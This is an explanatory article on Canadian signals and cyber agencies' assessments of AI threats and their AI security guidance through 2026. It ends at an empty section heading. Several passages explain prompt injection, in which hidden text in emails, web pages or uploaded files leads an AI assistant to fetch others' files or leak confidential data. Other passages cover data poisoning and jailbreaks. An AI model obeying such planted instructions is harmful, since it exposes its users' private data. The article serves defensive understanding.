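# Canada's Communications Security Establishment and Cyber Centre on AI security

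## The two agencies and their warnings about AI up to 2025

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) is Canada's agency for foreign signals intelligence, cyber security and foreign cyber operations. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, or Cyber Centre, is the part of CSE that defends federal networks and advises organizations and the public. Both have warned about the malicious use of artificial intelligence since 2019, when a report on threats to elections first raised the subject. At first they were worried about faked video and text. By late 2024 the Cyber Centre was saying that AI helped both criminals and hostile states, and in 2026 it was tracking AI-assisted attacks on Canadian systems.

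CSE began in 1946 as a peacetime code-breaking unit inside the National Research Council. The Communications Security Establishment Act, in force since August 2019, gives it a five-part mandate: foreign intelligence, cyber security, defensive cyber operations, active cyber operations, and technical help to federal police, security and defence bodies. Except when providing that help, CSE may not direct its activities at Canadians or at anyone in Canada.

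The Cyber Centre opened in October 2018, bringing together cyber security staff from CSE and two other federal bodies. It defends federal networks and leads the government's operational response to incidents on them. It also offers advice, warnings, some free tools and help with incidents to provinces, municipalities, Indigenous governments, hospitals, pipeline companies, small firms and private citizens. They are free to ignore the advice because the Cyber Centre is not a regulator. In June 2025, the federal government introduced Bill C-8, which would place binding cyber security duties on designated operators in sectors such as telecommunications, banking, energy and transport, and have sector regulators enforce them.

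### Allied guidance and the language of probability

Canada belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The partners' cyber agencies often "co-seal" advice, which means that one agency leads the work and the others put their names to it. The Cyber Centre co-sealed the 2023 *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. Agencies outside the Five Eyes can also take part. For example, the Cyber Centre joined France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, in issuing *Joint guidance on building trust in artificial intelligence*. A co-seal shows that several governments support the advice, but it adds no legal force.

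The Cyber Centre uses fixed expressions for probability in its own judgements. The scale in its *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026* runs from "almost no chance" (1 to 9%) through "very unlikely" (10 to 24%), "unlikely" (25 to 39%), "roughly even chance" (40 to 59%), "likely" (60 to 74%) and "very likely" (75 to 89%) to "almost certainly" (90 to 99%). CSE prints the same scale in its election reports. Analysts base these percentages on logic, available information and earlier judgements, not on statistical calculation.

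A likelihood term expresses how confident the analysts are that a statement is true, not how large the effect is. If AI is "almost certainly" helping attackers, it could be helping them a little or a lot. Many sentences in the assessments have no likelihood term, so the reader has to guess how sure the analysts are.

### AI in the National Cyber Threat Assessments

The National Cyber Threat Assessment (NCTA) is the Cyber Centre's main public forecast. It comes out every two years and draws on classified and open sources, so outsiders can check only part of its reasoning.

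Analysts finished the Cyber Centre's *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2023-2024* on 4 October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It discusses deepfakes (synthetic video, images or audio of real people) under disinformation, and machine learning under "disruptive technologies", alongside cryptocurrency and quantum computing. The discussion of machine learning mostly covers the risk that someone will fool a model. As an example, it shows a photograph of a porcupine fish with a faint pattern laid over it. A person still sees the fish, but an image recognition model labels it a grizzly bear. The Cyber Centre pointed out that an attacker might hide malware from security software in the same way, or infer private information in a model's training data by asking the model carefully chosen questions.

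The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2024) released the next edition on 30 October 2024, and this time AI was the first of five trends. The emphasis had also shifted from the weaknesses of machine learning models, which the report now barely mentioned, to attackers' use of AI.

| Edition | Judgement | Term | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023-2024 | Attackers will make more use of deepfakes in influence campaigns | Very likely | A March 2022 deepfake of Ukraine's President Zelenskyy asking his soldiers to surrender |
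| 2023-2024 | The most immediate illicit use of deepfakes is against women | Almost certainly | Researchers' estimates that 95% of deepfake videos contain non-consensual pornography, about 90% of it depicting women |
| 2023-2024 | Attackers are deceiving machine learning algorithms to help spread misinformation and email fraud | Very likely | A cited source, with no incident described |
| 2025-2026 | AI is lowering barriers to entry and improving the quality, scale and precision of malicious activity | Almost certainly | Cited sources and a count of harmful generative AI incidents |
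| 2025-2026 | Skilled attackers will try to misuse AI in novel ways within two years, including by automating parts of an attack | Almost certainly | A forecast, with no incident described |
| 2025-2026 | Criminals and states are using language models to manipulate their targets | Almost certainly | Personalized phishing emails in good grammar; deepfakes of trusted people |
| 2025-2026 | States are generating fake social media accounts and personas | Very likely | Reports of AI-made articles, images and videos in campaigns by China, Russia, Iran and Israel, among others |
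| 2025-2026 | Foreign intelligence services are using AI to find patterns in bulk data | Very likely | A cited source, with no incident described |
| 2025-2026 | AI laboratories and similar organizations are now more prominent targets | Very likely | A cited source, with no incident described |

The only numbers behind the headline judgement are counts of publicly reported cases of harm or near harm from generative AI worldwide, which rose from 36 in 2022 to 107 in 2023 and were projected to reach 138 in 2024, based on the first half of that year. These counts are weak support for a claim about cyber attacks because they cover generative AI harms in general, and they would rise as more people used the technology and more journalists wrote about it, even if hackers did not use it. The judgement may well rest on better evidence that CSE cannot publish. On the public evidence, it is easy to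 see how AI could help write phishing messages, but the claim that it helps hackers break into systems was mostly a prediction in 2024.

The prediction held up. In *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), an advisory dated 21 November 2026, the Cyber Centre said it was tracking several tools that automate parts of an intrusion. It still cited the 2025-2026 edition for its general view of AI. The 2027-2028 edition, due that autumn by the usual timetable, had apparently not yet come out.

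Between the two editions, the Cyber Centre published a separate paper on AI text generators, which it called a growing threat to Canada's information ecosystem. According to *Canadian Centre for Cyber Security publishes assessment*, a summary by the law firm DWW, the paper was published on 17 January 2024 and used information up to 26 June 2023. That lag of nearly seven months is long for this subject.

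### Elections

The election reports count cases of AI use, which the NCTA mostly does not. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) released the fourth in the series on 6 December 2023. *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2023) found at least one reported cyber incident in 26% of the national elections held worldwide in 2022, up from 10% in 2015. It also found online disinformation in all 146 national elections held between the previous report, in July 2021, and the spring of 2023. CSE described the number of reported cases of synthetic content in election disinformation as relatively low, and later counted one election targeted with generative AI in that period.

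CSE's *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025) deals only with AI and uses information up to 27 January 2025. It covers 151 elections in 2023 and 2024, counting the 2024 European Parliament vote as 27 elections, one for each member state. It counts 102 reported cases of generative AI being used to interfere with or influence 41 of these elections, or 27%.

Sixty of the cases were disinformation campaigns built on synthetic content. Others were botnets, networks of automated social media accounts with AI-made profile pictures or AI-written posts. CSE gives 34 botnet cases in its summary but 36 in the body of the report, which matches the sum of the yearly figures. In at least six elections, someone used sexual deepfakes to harass or intimidate politicians, mainly women and LGBTQ people.

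The number of synthetic disinformation campaigns rose from 7 in 2023 to 53 in 2024, partly because all 27 European votes took place in 2024. The share of elections with such a campaign is a fairer measure, and it rose from 14% to 27% by CSE's figures. CSE believes the true totals are almost certainly higher because much of this activity goes unreported or undetected. Nobody could credibly identify who was behind about half the cases. CSE attributed 19% to Russia or actors aligned with it, 17% to domestic actors, 11% to China or actors aligned with it, and 2% to Iran.

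CSE thinks it likely that most foreign AI-made content never gains much visibility in democracies, and that the pieces that do are usually seen because well-known people share them. German intelligence found that a Russian network called Doppelganger, which uses AI to imitate news sites such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Guardian*, drew only 800,000 views across 700 fake websites between November 2023 and August 2024. A deepfake accusing Tim Walz, then a candidate for US vice-president, of abusing a student got little attention until influential American commentators shared it.

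CSE had less to report on hacking. It knew of three phishing campaigns against political and government organizations in the two years, and could not tell whether AI was used in any of them. It cited cases from elsewhere instead. A researcher at Oxford had used ChatGPT and other models to draft, but not send, personalized phishing emails to more than 600 members of the British Parliament. In 2024, thieves impersonated a chief financial officer on a video call and got an employee in Hong Kong to transfer nearly $35 million (Canadian). These cases show how the tools could be used against a campaign office, but are not evidence that anyone had used them that way.

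In 2023, CSE judged that foreign adversaries would "likely" use generative AI against the next Canadian federal election, or "very likely" when it included hacktivists. By 2025 it thought it "very likely" that China, Russia and Iran would all use AI tools to try to interfere in that year's election, but "very unlikely" that disinformation or any AI-enabled cyber activity would fundamentally undermine the integrity of the vote. These two judgements are reasonably consistent, because attempts cost little, few reach many people, and Canadians vote in federal elections on paper ballots that officials count by hand. CSE was a little careless, though, in describing "very unlikely" as a chance of roughly 10 to 30%, since its own scale stops at 24%. Even 24% is much higher than most people would take "very unlikely" to mean.

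### Ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In its 2025-2026 assessment, the Cyber Centre attributed the growth of ransomware mainly to a business model in which developers lease their software to affiliates, who then need much less skill. It did not include AI in its explanation. Ransomware incidents known to the Cyber Centre had grown by an average of 26% a year since 2021, despite a dip in 2022.

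By 28 January 2026, when it published its Ransomware Threat Outlook 2025 to 2027, the Cyber Centre was citing AI as a factor in ransomware attacks. The Canadian Press article *Criminals using AI to commit ransomware attacks, cybersecurity centre warns* (CFJC Today, 2026) reported that the agency sees ransomware groups using AI to find weak points they can exploit, write malware, fake images of people and negotiate with victims automatically. AI also helps criminals who lack technical skill or resources. The agency's announcement, *Cyber Centre releases Ransomware Threat Outlook 2025 to 2027* (2026), added that AI has made these attacks cheaper and faster to carry out and harder to detect.

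AI's share of the rise in ransomware is hard to estimate. Incidents were climbing quickly before AI tools worked well, and the leasing model would have kept increasing them anyway. The Cyber Centre's advice was much the same as before AI became a concern: updating software, turning on multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), keeping backups and being wary of phishing. It also warns organizations when it sees signs that an attack is being prepared. In 2024 it sent 336 such notices to more than 300 Canadian organizations, and it estimates that they saved up to $18 million.

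### The guide for people who use generative AI

These warnings concern what attackers do with AI, but the Cyber Centre also has a short public guide for people who use it themselves. It first published the guide, numbered ITSAP.00.041, in July 2023 as *Generative artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). The Government of Canada (2023) told federal institutions to put safeguards in place in line with the guide.

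The current version, the Cyber Centre's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI)*, keeps the original eight risks. Criminals can use the technology for disinformation, phishing and malicious code. Users create two more risks when they type confidential information into a prompt or accept insecure code that a model has written. Poisoned datasets and biased content are problems in the training material. The last risk is theft of intellectual property, which AI may let a sophisticated attacker carry out faster and in bulk.

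The advice for organizations is to use multi-factor authentication, patch promptly, monitor networks, keep up with new threats and train staff to recognize manipulation. Those that use generative AI should also write down what it may be used for and who reviews the results, and should keep personal and sensitive corporate data out of prompts. Individuals should check AI-made content against credible sources, post less about themselves online, and confirm unusual requests through a second, trusted channel. Most of this is good practice with or without AI. Confirming requests through a second channel is probably the most useful of these measures, because it works even when a faked voice is perfect.

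CSE's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025), an entry in an open-data catalogue, dates the guide 10 December 2025, though the revision itself may be older. In 2023 the Cyber Centre wrote that people with little coding experience could use AI to make malware that "could cause a nuisance"; the revised guide says such malware "could disrupt a business or organization". It also drops a remark that generative AI "doesn't actually understand concepts". Instead of telling organizations to choose training datasets carefully, it now tells them to choose a vendor carefully and ask how the vendor obtained and validated its data. This is more realistic, since few organizations train their own models. The revision adds advice to ask whether a task needs AI at all and a warning to individuals about sharing private information with AI tools. It still gives Google's Bard and LaMDA as current examples,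 long after Google replaced them.

Data poisoning, the sixth risk on the list, means tampering with training data to change how a model behaves. The Cyber Centre describes it as injecting malicious code into the dataset. This is narrower than the usual meaning, which also covers adding false examples that look ordinary. For example, if a company trains a spam filter on messages that users have labelled, an attacker could label thousands of fraudulent messages as harmless, and the filter would learn to let similar ones through. The question to the vendor matters because the damage happens before anyone uses the product, and the buyer is unlikely to notice it.

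Prompt injection happens later, while the model is in use. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in an email or web page, and an AI assistant asked to summarize it may follow those instructions instead of the user's. A plain chatbot would probably give a misleading answer, but an assistant that can open files or send messages could give away confidential data.

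Neither version of the guide mentions prompt injection. *Top 10 artificial intelligence security actions*, a separate Cyber Centre publication, includes defending against it in the first action. Someone who reads only the introductory guide will learn to be careful about what they type into an AI tool, but not that the material the tool processes can also be dangerous.

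## Guidance on building AI securely, and CSE's own use of AI, 2023 to 2025

The Cyber Centre wrote its generative AI guide for people who use the technology. The main guidance for those who build or deploy AI systems is the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in November 2023. According to the New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre's 2023 notice of the same title, the UK led the work and 23 agencies from 18 countries signed. New Zealand's agency called the guidelines the first of their kind to be agreed globally, although the signatories did not include China or India.

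Canada apparently did little more than sign the guidelines. In a short announcement titled *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said it was "pleased to join" the British and American agencies, and did not claim any part in the drafting. Seventeen outside organizations contributed to the guidelines, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Input from the companies with the most to do under the guidelines probably made the advice more practical, but it may also have made it milder.

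The guidelines cover all kinds of machine learning, from image classifiers to chatbots, but not software that follows hand-written rules. They add to ordinary cyber security practice because AI systems also face "adversarial machine learning", the agencies' term for attacks that exploit weaknesses in a model or in the data, software and suppliers behind it. An attacker might make the model perform badly, get it to take actions the user isn't authorized to take, or extract sensitive information from it. The agencies give prompt injection and data poisoning as examples.

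### Providers answer for their customers' security

The central principle is that suppliers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. Customers usually cannot see how a developer trained a model, and few would have the expertise to judge the risks if they could. A developer can fix a weakness once, so that thousands of customers do not each have to find it and work around it.

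The provider should build in protections and make the most secure setting the default. If it cannot remove a risk, it should explain to customers what risk they and their users are accepting and how to use the component safely. It should also supply good audit logs, the records investigators need after an attack, at no extra charge.

The agencies define a provider broadly enough to include a public authority that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A government office that builds a chatbot on a company's model is therefore both the company's customer and a provider to the public. It can expect the company to secure the model, but the office is responsible for the chatbot.

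### The four stages

The provider starts the design stage by checking that AI is the right tool for the task. It works out who might attack the system and what harm would follow, and trains its staff to recognize the threats. It considers security when choosing a model, and may find that a simpler one is easier to explain and audit. It treats any outside model as untrusted code, because loading a model file can let an attacker run programs on the machine. If the system can take actions, such as changing files, the provider limits those actions.

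The guidance on development mostly covers suppliers and records. The agencies advise providers to get components from verified sources, hold suppliers to the standards they apply to other software, and have an alternative ready for critical systems. Providers should track their models, data, prompts and logs, and be able to restore them to a known good state after an attack. They should also document where the training data came from, what the system is for and how it might fail, and manage "technical debt", the shortcuts engineers take to finish quickly and have to repair later. The agencies expect a lot of technical debt in AI because development is fast and the field has few settled standards.

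Once a model is deployed, an attacker can steal its weights, the numbers that training produces, or query it often enough to reconstruct how it works. Similar queries can also reveal its training data. The provider therefore controls access and looks for suspicious queries. It publishes a cryptographic hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Before release, it tests the system, including by "red teaming", in which testers act as attackers. It also plans for incidents, trains people to respond to them and keeps offline backups.

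Once the system is running, the provider monitors its outputs for sudden or gradual changes and logs its inputs as far as privacy law allows. Updates install automatically by default. But changing a model, its data or its prompts can change how the whole system behaves, so the provider treats a major update like a new version and tests it again. The provider also shares what it learns and lets outside researchers look for and report flaws.

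As an illustration, suppose that a provincial benefits office adds a chatbot that reads citizens' files and answers questions about their claims.

- **Design:** The office lets the chatbot open only the file of the citizen who has logged in, and gives it no power to change records or send messages. This defeats a prompt injection attack in which someone uploads a document with hidden text telling the chatbot to fetch other people's files. The chatbot may still try to obey, but it cannot reach the files.
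- **Development:** The office gets the model from a verified supplier and compares its hash with the one the supplier published. This catches an attacker who has swapped in an altered copy. It would not reveal that someone had poisoned the supplier's training data, so the office also needs to know where that data came from.
- **Deployment:** The office has trained the model further on old case files, and an attacker could ask thousands of questions to draw out personal details from them. The office limits the number of queries and blocks accounts that seem to be probing. It would be safer still not to train on the files.
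- **Operation:** Staff review logs of what people ask. A thief with a stolen password who tries one wording after another to get around the chatbot's rules leaves a pattern, and the office can close the account. The logs now contain citizens' private affairs, so the office has to protect them as well.

The design measure is the strongest of these because it works even when the attacker has completely fooled the model. The query limits and logs depend on a person or software detecting the attack in time.

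### Later papers that Canada signed

The Cyber Centre co-signed four more papers over the next two years, each on a narrower subject. It announced the first two in 2024, in *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* and *Joint advisory on deploying AI systems securely*. In 2025 it co-signed ANSSI's paper on trust in AI. The other 2025 paper, which it announced in *Joint guidance on principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence*, covers operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes such as water treatment.

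| Paper | Year | Agency the Cyber Centre joined | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | 2024 | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Advice for organizations that use AI, whether they host the system themselves or rely on another company |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | 2024 | US National Security Agency (NSA) | How to protect a system that someone else built, and the computers and networks around it |
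| *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* | 2025 | ANSSI, France | Match the system's autonomy to the risk; map its suppliers and its links to other systems; do not let AI automate critical actions |
| *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* | 2025 | US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Four principles for infrastructure operators: understand AI, consider its use in operational technology, set up governance and assurance, and build in safety and security |

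Canada was the only Five Eyes member that did not sign the partners' May 2025 paper on AI data security. NSA (2025) listed American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies as co-signers. The NSA did not explain Canada's absence. The paper covers poisoned data and data suppliers, so the absence probably does not reflect any disagreement about the threat.

In 2023 the agencies had asked for "appropriate restrictions" on what an AI system could do. The French paper has the firmest rule of the four, with ANSSI and the Cyber Centre recommending a ban on using AI to automate critical actions. They still accepted AI in critical processes with safeguards. Presumably an AI system may advise a water plant operator on chlorine levels, but a person should change them.

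According to the Communications Security Establishment's annual report for 2025-2026, a group called NoName claimed in October 2025 to have gained access to a Quebec municipality's water treatment plant, including its pumps and chlorine dosing. CSE did not mention AI in connection with the case. But if an AI system could operate the same controls, an attacker could also reach them by manipulating that system.

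### Voluntary and general advice

The main objection to this guidance is that it is voluntary and much of it is too general to check. Under the 2023 guidelines, for example, a provider should release a system only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation". The agencies do not set a pass mark or a minimum number of tests, so even a careless company could claim to have complied.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre and its partners answered part of this in the guidelines themselves. They accepted that not every measure will apply to every organization, and told readers to consider the advice alongside their own uses of AI and the attackers they are likely to face. This is a fair defence of general wording, because eighteen countries would have struggled to agree on detailed tests, and tests from 2023 would have aged quickly. The broad advice to limit what an AI system can do has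 lasted better, and applies just as well to agentic AI, which separate guidance covered in 2026.

It does not justify leaving all of the guidance voluntary. The agencies admit that designing for security takes "significant resources" throughout a system's life. The provider pays for that work, while its customers and their users suffer much of the harm if it neglects security. A company tempted to do so is the least likely to accept responsibility for its customers just because the agencies have asked it to. Buyers can partly address this by putting the measures into their contracts, and the guidelines already advise organizations to hold AI suppliers to their usual software standards. A federal department could do this effectively, but a small town probably could not.

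### CSE's AI Strategy

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) builds AI systems and advises others on them. It set out its plans in an AI Strategy issued under Caroline Xavier, then its chief. Scott Jones had succeeded her by November 2026, according to CP24's *We are not doomed* (2026). In the strategy, CSE commits to developing new AI capabilities for its missions, championing responsible and secure AI, and countering adversaries who use AI. It bases these commitments on four "cornerstones".

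For the first, people, CSE wants to train its whole workforce to use AI, hire more specialists and keep employees accountable for the results. The second is partnerships, because CSE admits that technology companies and universities have advantages it may be unable to match. CSE used to analyze its data largely with tools it had built itself, but it now expects to buy more of its tools.

Under the ethics cornerstone, CSE promises a "Responsible AI Toolkit" and a process for assessing the risks of each new use, including whether CSE has the legal authority for it. Under the infrastructure cornerstone, CSE has to decide how much AI work to move to secure cloud services, since it has always run its own supercomputers for security reasons. It also wants analysts to always know whether an algorithm generated the data they are viewing.

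The strategy has many goals but no budget or deadlines, so outsiders cannot tell whether CSE is on schedule. Parts of it are out of date, such as the claims that language models have "no concept of numeracy" and are not designed to be capable of reasoning. Its list of dangers to CSE's own systems is less dated, and includes prompt injection, poisoned models, the extraction of sensitive training data, and vendors adding AI to their products without CSE vetting it.

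CSE also says it is exploring how AI could support foreign cyber operations, in which it disrupts targets abroad. Its annual report for 2025-2026 describes several such operations against ransomware groups, drug brokers and extremists, but does not mention AI in any of them.

### Translation and malware detection

The strategy describes CSE's current use of AI in more detail. CSE's linguists receive far more foreign communications, in hundreds of languages, than they could read in full. Machine translation gives analysts a rough version that they can search, and a linguist checks the translation before anyone uses it in a report or a decision. CSE says its models are highly competitive with those of the world's leading AI laboratories and in many cases better. It has not published the comparison, and the claim may hold mainly for languages that commercial developers neglect.

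The linguist's check helps keep bad translations out of reports. It does much less to catch a bad translation that makes an important message look unimportant, because an analyst may never pick that message out, and then no linguist will see it. CSE would have to check a sample of the material that the system ranked low to find such misses. CSE does not say whether it does this.

CSE uses machine learning in network defence to find patterns in very large amounts of data and to recognize malware. Foreign states often attack federal networks with custom malware that commercial antivirus software may not recognize. CSE's own classifier can detect malware that nobody has seen before. It quarantines suspicious files for later analysis.

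CSE cannot examine every such file by hand, so it uses commercial antivirus software as a check. Analysts mark the files that the classifier flagged but the antivirus software did not. If the antivirus software later identifies one of them as malware, they know the classifier was right and can use the case to improve it. This method provides reliable examples with little effort, but it works least well on the most important files, those containing custom malware that no antivirus company has come across. The antivirus software may never flag these files, so analysts cannot use it to distinguish them from the classifier's false alarms.

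The classifier quarantines files without human approval, which shows the limits of CSE's promise of human control. CSE's ethical principles say that an expert "must validate" AI outputs that support decisions. Elsewhere in the strategy, CSE requires only that an expert remain responsible for them "wherever appropriate". Automatic quarantine is sensible because delay could do harm and staff can release the file later. The weaker rule would matter more if CSE applied it to a decision about a person.

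In 2018, CSE also publicly released the code for UMAP, an algorithm it first used to analyze malware. UMAP takes items described by many measurements and draws a simple map that places similar items close together. By the time of the strategy, users had downloaded it more than 40 million times and over 13,000 studies had cited it. Epidemiologists used it on COVID-19 data. UMAP is the best public evidence of CSE's skill in AI, because outsiders can test it.

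### What CSE reported for 2025-2026

The Communications Security Establishment's annual report for April 2025 to March 2026 was out by 30 June 2026, when Khan (2026) wrote about it in *Annual defence report says federal agency issued 4K foreign intel briefs*. Most of the AI work it describes was still in development or testing. The main project is a tool for intelligence analysts that uses large language models to translate more than 200 languages into English and French. It can also extract relevant information from large datasets, group material by theme, search by meaning instead of exact words, and answer questions in a chat window.

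CSE already had machine translation, so the chat window and search by meaning are probably the larger changes. They also make the tool similar to the benefits office's chatbot, since both read text that outsiders wrote. A foreign target who suspected that CSE was listening could try prompt injection through an ordinary message. CSE says it works within clear risk frameworks and guardrails but has not described them.

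CSE's researchers also built and tested custom models for urgent needs, such as sorting large volumes of multimedia. They made datasets for testing how a model behaves before CSE or its partners deploy it, the kind of evaluation the 2023 guidelines call for. They ran training courses and monthly office hours for colleagues. CSE and Public Safety Canada co-chaired the G7's cyber security working group during Canada's 2025 presidency, and CSE helped write the group's technical guidance on AI.

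The report gives many figures, including 3,976 foreign intelligence reports and 3,216 cyber incidents handled, but none measures what AI contributed. It does not show how many intelligence reports began with a machine translation, how often the malware classifier was wrong or how much time the tools saved.

### The review of AI in national security

In 2024, the federal National Security Transparency Advisory Group called on Canada's security agencies to publish detailed descriptions of the AI they use and plan to use. CSE and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) agreed that transparency mattered but said their security mandates limited what they could disclose, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Spy watchdog reviewing Canadian security agencies' use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

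CSE has a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret, since an attacker who knew how the malware classifier worked could design malware to evade it. But publishing error rates and the rules for human review would reveal much less. Some other agencies have been a little more open. In CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026), a CSIS spokesman described an upcoming pilot of tools for transcription, translation and document review, and said that the service assesses the risks of AI tools it is considering. The article's account of CSE comes from the published strategy.

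On 27 October 2025 the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), which has access to secret material, notified ministers that it had begun a review of AI in national security and intelligence work. In the letter, published as *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), NSIRA's chair, Marie Deschamps, wrote that the review would examine how departments define, use and govern AI. She wanted it to provide a baseline for later reviews and identify any gaps or risks that might need more attention. The letter went to 13 ministers, including the prime minister, with copies to CSE's chief and 21 other senior officials, including the heads of some bodies not usually associated with intelligence, such as the Canadian Food Inspection Agency.

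NSIRA can see classified and legally privileged information, though not Cabinet confidences, and Deschamps said that the review might include independent inspections of technical systems. Inspections would be more useful than reading policies, because a rule that an expert must check every output has little effect if the expert has only a few seconds for each one. In 2025-2026, CSE took part in an NSIRA pilot that used new methods to examine CSE's technical information and systems over a short period.

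Because the review involves so many organizations, it may not examine CSE's own systems in much depth. NSIRA lists the review as in progress and has published no findings.

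## Advice on frontier and agentic AI, January to August 2026

Until early 2026, the Cyber Centre's advice on AI mostly covered how to build AI systems, choose a vendor and avoid typing secrets into the systems. That April, it began advising organizations to change how they maintain all their software, because the newest AI models could find and exploit flaws in it.

### The ten actions

In March 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published a primer (ITSAP.10.049) that lists ten AI security actions in three groups. These actions supplement the Centre's ten general IT security actions. The Centre later added a section to the primer on frontier AI, the most capable models available at a given time.

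| Group | Actions | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting against adversarial use of AI | 1. Block prompt injection and jailbreaks (wording that gets a model to break its rules). 2. Defend against deepfakes and impersonation. 3. Harden defences against AI-powered attacks and fraud. | Attackers who use or manipulate AI to break in, deceive staff or steal money |
| Protecting AI systems | 4. Test models by attacking them. 5. Guard against data poisoning. 6. Control data use and prevent model theft. 7. Secure engineering and the supply chain. | Attackers who tamper with an organization's models and data, or copy them |
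| Protecting users and business processes | 8. Put privacy and vendor controls in contracts. 9. Keep human oversight. 10. Watch for declining accuracy, invented answers, bias and overreliance. | Leaks and bad decisions, often with no attacker involved |

Prompt injection fits awkwardly in the first group because the attacker targets the organization's own AI system, but the advice on it is good. The Cyber Centre tells organizations to give models less private data, expose them to less untrusted content and limit their ability to communicate with the outside. To steal data, an attacker usually needs private data the model can access, untrusted content that carries instructions to the model, and a way to send the data out, so removing any one of these can stop the theft.

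The Cyber Centre supports most of the actions with an example, though some examples are more convincing than others. It supports securing the supply chain with the case of NullBulge, a group that hid malicious code in popular AI tools in 2024 and used it to steal data and spread ransomware. It supports hardening defences against AI-powered attacks with a rise of almost 150% in ransomware attacks in early 2025, but doesn't estimate how much of the rise AI caused.

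The same month, the Cyber Centre joined Australian-led guidance on AI suppliers, along with partners including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, according to its announcement, *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a notice from New Zealand's cyber agency, NCSC-NZ, dates the guidance to 6 March and lists data, models, software, hardware and third-party services as the components it covers.

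### What Claude Mythos changed

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview. Two days later the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's counterpart to CSE, published information on the security implications. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published *Frontier artificial intelligence* the same month. The Cyber Centre wrote that Mythos had shown "unprecedented capabilities" in finding software flaws on its own, writing code to exploit zero-days (flaws the vendor does not know about or has not fixed) and running multi-stage attacks.

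The Cyber Centre did not give test results for any of this. It did pass on a caution from its British counterpart, which had found AI much weaker at attacking industrial control systems, although the latest models were the first to make consistent progress. Operators of power grids and water plants therefore had more time to prepare than operators of office networks, though probably not much more.

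The publication describes three risks. The first is automated discovery of flaws, which is especially serious when the flaw is in a component that many products share. The second is better attacks. A model can link several steps together, learn from a failed attempt and try again with altered code, or write individual phishing messages in bulk. The third is that defenders may not keep up, because attackers of every skill level may have the same tools. The Cyber Centre told organizations to assume that AI-driven attacks could move faster than vendors can publish fixes and faster than organizations can install them.

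Much of its advice is familiar. Organizations should disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet, retire products that vendors no longer support, and divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the most valuable data. They should also use multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, and check that every user, device and AI agent is authorized before giving it access to each new resource.

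The Cyber Centre also wants organizations to move from detecting attacks by signature to detecting them by behaviour. A signature is a known feature of a piece of malware, so it is of little use against code that a model has just rewritten. Behaviour is harder to disguise, and software can flag it without recognizing the program responsible, for example when an accountant's computer starts copying the personnel database at night. Legitimate work can also look unusual, so this method is likely to produce more false alarms, which someone has to check.

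### Shorter testing of patches

The most debatable advice is about patches, the updates that fix flaws. The Cyber Centre suggests checking for them daily and scheduling more frequent outages to install them. It also recommends spending less time testing patches and accepting the added risk.

Suppose a hospital tests every patch for 14 days before installing it. During that time, the vendor has already disclosed that a flaw exists, and an attacker can study the patch to find it. Testing for two days instead would remove 12 days of exposure, although two days may still be too long against an attacker who needs only hours. Faster patching does not help against a zero-day until the vendor releases a patch.

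Hospitals test patches because some patches break things. Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), raised this problem the same month in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OSFI asks banks to test and install patches faster, but warns that frequent updates can increase the risk of outages and instability. If a bank cannot patch immediately, OSFI suggests restricting access and dividing the network to limit the damage. Haste is also a security risk, because if an attacker has tampered with the vendor's update, customers who test less will install the malicious version sooner.

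The Cyber Centre does not discuss these drawbacks in its frontier AI publication, though in its primer it advises organizations to have recovery plans for faulty deployments. Shorter testing is probably right for a web server, which attackers can reach directly and staff can restore from a backup. It is harder to justify for a controller in a water plant, where a bad patch could do as much harm as the attack it was meant to prevent. The primer prioritizes systems exposed to the internet, and the advice on testing would have been better with the same distinction.

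### Running while disconnected

The Cyber Centre also told operators of critical infrastructure to be ready to work in a "compromised or disconnected state". On 17 April it launched the CIREN initiative to help them maintain essential services through long cyber disruptions (*Cyber Centre launches new initiative to help Canada’s critical infrastructure*, 2026). Lexpert's *Canadian Centre for Cyber Security rolls out initiative* reported that operators should prepare to isolate critical systems for up to three months, test their plans for running independently and plan how to rebuild.

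In *Critical Infrastructure Resilience and Escalated Threat Navigation initiative*, the Cyber Centre judged that state-sponsored hackers are "very likely" targeting Canadian infrastructure networks now in order to disrupt them later. It treats AI as making this danger worse. With partners including the American, British and New Zealand agencies, it promoted physical isolation in *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems*, so that services can continue even if an attacker controls the operator's office network.

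Isolation is a strong defence because it works even against unknown flaws, but it is hard to combine with daily patching. A plant that has cut its outside connections has to bring in updates by hand and manage without remote vendor support, so operators have good reason to rehearse isolation well before an attack.

### Project Glasswing

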